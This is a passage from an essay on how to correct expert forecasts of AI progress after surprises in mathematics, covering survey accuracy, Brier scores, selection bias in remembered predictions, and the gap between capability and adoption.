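The simplest correction would be to assume that every forecast was too long by the same factor as the one for maths. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected the Putnam milestone to take about 3.6 times as long as it did. Dividing their other predicted waiting times by 3.6 gives early 2018 for robots that fold laundry and about 2019 for self-driving trucks, and both dates are much less accurate than the original forecasts.

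Before the result was known, Christiano proposed a more modest adjustment. Olympiad gold would raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world enormously) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. The same evidence would raise a 5% chance to about 9.5%, an important change, but the event would still be unlikely.

A surprise in maths should change a forecast for another field more if the cause of the surprise also applies there. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If forecasters underestimated AI in maths, that is a good reason to expect earlier dates for such work, especially if the old forecast assumed no new training method would arrive. The 2022 forecasters' errors on general knowledge and reading also suggest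 that they had underestimated language models more broadly, not just at maths.

The same people were too optimistic about other technology, though. They expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million. In the 2021 contest, progress on recognising deliberately distorted images was slower than the forecasters expected. A general instruction to predict faster progress would therefore have made some of their forecasts worse.

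Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a job and forecasts of when employers will rely on it also need separate corrections. A forecast for office work might have AI able to do a job in 2032 and employers relying on it three years later. If progress in maths justifies moving the first date to 2029, it still gives no reason to change the three-year delay. Maths has almost no such delay, because a checked proof is already the finished product. The maths record can therefore show that forecasters underestimated capability, but not whether they misjudge how long hospitals or employers take to adopt AI.

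### The forecasts people remember

People remember the Putnam and radiology forecasts because both were so wrong. For a fairer sample, Levermore (2023) scored all 32 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, 6.5 years after the researchers answered. The researchers had expected AI to manage about nine by then, and Levermore judged that it had managed ten. Progress was faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

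Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Lengthening or shortening all their predicted waits by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29. A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than always saying 50%, and Levermore had to make some subjective judgements, but the result doesn't suggest that experts always predict AI advances too late.

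When Levermore reviewed the survey, neither of its maths milestones had been met, as the researchers had expected. A reader in early 2023 would have had no reason to single out maths as the field where the researchers' forecasts were badly wrong.

Long-range forecasts that already have a known result also tend to be ones that underestimated AI's progress. If someone predicted in 2016 that AI would reach a milestone in 2050, the date could prove too late in any year before then, but it couldn't prove too early until 2050. If half of 100 such predictions will prove too late and half too early, every one with a known result in 2026 would be one that was too late. The Putnam and Millennium forecasts are of this kind, so a list of them would lean towards underestimates even if forecasters had no bias. The Olympiad forecasts are better evidence because they had a fixed deadline that AI could have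 missed.

The wording of a question can also change the forecast. When researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of writing a top-40 song, their median answer was ten. But their median answer was only 27.5% when they were asked how likely this was within ten years. Someone scoring the survey could make the researchers look more or less cautious by choosing which answer to quote.

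Some maths forecasts were too early. One commenter on a forecasting forum recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would basically solve maths by 2023, through reinforcement learning on formal proofs. Correct forecasts are easier to find afterwards, because the people who made them have a reason to mention them. Within minutes of Aaronson posting about the Riemann proof, a reader claimed to have won a one-penny bet that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027.
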